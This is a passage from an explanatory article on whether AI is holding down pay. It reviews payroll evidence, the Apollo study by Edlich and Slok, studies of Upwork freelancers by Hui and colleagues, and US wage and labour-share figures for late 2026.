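Payroll records can reduce the problem in the design studio example because they follow individual workers. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that trends in annual base pay, adjusted for inflation, differed little by age or exposure to AI, in contrast to the wide gap in young people's employment.

Among workers who stayed with the same firm, real base pay grew more slowly in the more exposed jobs, and not only for the young. The difference was small, but changes in who is employed could hide an effect like this. Starting pay had no obvious relationship with exposure among young new hires, but it rose slightly faster in exposed jobs among older ones.

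The Stanford economists suggest that wages may be slow to adjust, or that the kinds of effects Autor and Thompson describe may cancel each other out. Starting pay helps test the first explanation, because firms have no existing salary to cut when they hire someone. Starting pay still held up for young recruits in exposed jobs, although managers may hesitate to offer this year's graduates less than they offered last year's.

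Base pay also leaves out bonuses, overtime, commissions, tips and company shares, which make up more of people's income in the highly paid occupations most exposed to AI. Suppose an analyst earns a $150,000 salary and another $50,000 in bonuses and shares. If her employer halves the bonuses and shares, her total pay falls by 12.5%, but her base pay doesn't change.

### A study that found the opposite

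In *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*, Edlich and Slok (2026), of the investment firm Apollo, found an effect on pay but none on employment. They compared 321 occupations from 2015 to 2025, using records of what people do with Claude to measure exposure to AI. After 2023, real wages grew 6.7 percentage points less in highly exposed occupations than in others. They suggest that firms are keeping the gains from AI by holding down wages instead of cutting staff. They estimate the lost wages at $28 billion a year across 5.8 million workers, or about $4,800 each.

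凤凰网 points out that only 11 of the 321 occupations count as highly exposed. The study's largest effect, a 24.3% decline for service workers, must therefore come from at most a handful of occupations. Ben Zipperer of the Economic Policy Institute, a Washington think tank, considers the sample too small for a convincing conclusion. He adds that a pay gap between exposed workers and others could exaggerate the harm. If AI makes software cheaper, companies can spend the savings elsewhere and raise other workers' pay, which widens the gap without lowering anyone's wages.

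Acemoglu sees no convincing evidence yet that AI has significantly affected pay in any industry or group. But he expects that AI may eventually reduce wages more than employment in the United States, where people change jobs often and the safety net is weak. Someone who can't afford a long search has to take a job that pays less.

### Freelancers

Clients on Upwork, a large online platform for freelance work, hire people for short projects and agree a new price each time, so both the amount of work and its price can change quickly.

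*The Short-Term Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Employment* (Hui, Reshef and Zhou, 2024, first released in 2023) used the work histories of about 80,000 Upwork freelancers from January 2022 to April 2023. It compared writers, editors and proofreaders with freelancers whose work ChatGPT affected less. The two groups had followed similar trends before ChatGPT's release. Afterwards, the writers, editors and proofreaders saw their monthly jobs fall by 2% and their monthly earnings by 5.2%, relative to the other freelancers. Designers and artists had almost identical losses after the image generators DALL-E 2 and Midjourney came out in 2022. Freelancers with better records fared no better, and possibly worse.

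The 2% probably understates the loss of work. Hui and colleagues also report that freelancers' chance of starting any job in a given month fell by about a tenth, and that those who found work took 4.7% fewer jobs. Together, these amount to a drop of roughly 14% (0.90 × 0.953 = 0.86). The figures probably differ because the study measured jobs on a scale that resembles a logarithm but allows zeros. Only about one freelancer in eight started a job in a typical month, and with so many zeros, changes on this scale aren't true percentages.

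By the same calculation, earnings fell by about 15%, hardly more than the number of jobs. This suggests that freelancers lost income mainly because they had less work, not because each job paid less. But the estimate is imprecise, and Hui and colleagues could not observe rates of pay directly or separate supply from demand. Their result doesn't contradict the ECB study's finding on wages, since an editor who still charges $40 an hour but works half as many hours has the same hourly wage and half the income.

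Ordinary employees may be better protected for now. In Brookings' *Is generative AI a job killer?*, Hui, Reshef and Zhou explain that employment contracts are more rigid and cover a mix of tasks, such as meetings and managing staff, that AI could not yet fully take over.

Later studies found larger effects, which varied by type of work. *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (2025) cites research by Demirci and colleagues in which job postings for automatable writing and coding fell 21% compared with more manual work, and postings for image creation fell 17%. It also cites Teutloff and colleagues, who found that demand for replaceable work such as writing and translation fell most sharply for short jobs. In fields where AI assists people, such as machine learning, skilled freelancers gained work and novices lost it.

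Translators completed fewer tasks and earned less after ChatGPT's release, while technical work benefited, according to *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025). But *From Producing to Validating* (2026) lists coding among the kinds of freelance work for which demand has fallen most. Both findings could be right if clients now use AI for simple programs and still pay people for difficult ones.

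Prices may be starting to fall as well. *Using the Tool That Replaces You* (2026) draws on interviews with 30 freelancers in Bangladesh, most of whom used AI. When clients use the same tools, they know how little time the work takes and expect to pay for less of it. Suppose a $200 job used to take ten hours and now takes five, and the client pays $100. The freelancer still earns $20 an hour but needs twice as many jobs to make the same income. Thirty interviews are too few to show how common this is.

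Like the 15-point gap in employment growth, the ECB study's wage result almost certainly leaves out freelancers.

### Slow wage growth in late 2026

Average hourly pay rose 3.0% in the year to November 2026, the smallest annual rise since May 2021, while inflation was near 4%, according to Carbonaro. In the year to November 2025, pay rose 3.5% and prices rose 2.7%, according to BLS's *Real Earnings* (2025). Real pay therefore went from rising 0.8% a year to falling about 1%. Slower pay growth accounts for 0.5 percentage points of that change and faster inflation for about 1.3.

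The slowdown may already be ending. *Six Takeaways from the November Jobs Report* (Baker, 2026) compares average pay for September to November with the previous three months and finds an annual growth rate of 3.6%, or 4.4% for workers below supervisory level. Baker cautions that these figures are erratic and subject to large revisions.

Pay by industry doesn't show an obvious effect of AI either. In the year to October, hourly pay rose 4.6% in the information industry, which includes publishing, film and web hosting, and 2.0% in private education and health services, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. But the information industry also lost 4% of its jobs, so its average pay may have risen partly because lower-paid people left, as in the design studio.

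AI could also be holding down pay in every occupation. Workers' share of the output of American nonfarm businesses fell to 52.8% in the second quarter of 2026, the lowest since records began in 1947, according to 凤凰网. The share would fall if AI were raising output without raising wages, but some researchers attribute the long decline to decades of automation, most of it before ChatGPT.

Even a large effect on the most exposed workers would hardly change the national average. If Edlich and Slok are right that AI has reduced the pay of 5.8 million people by 6.7%, and these people would otherwise earn average wages, then average pay across 160 million workers would be about 0.24% lower. Annual wage growth slowed by twice that much between November 2025 and November 2026.
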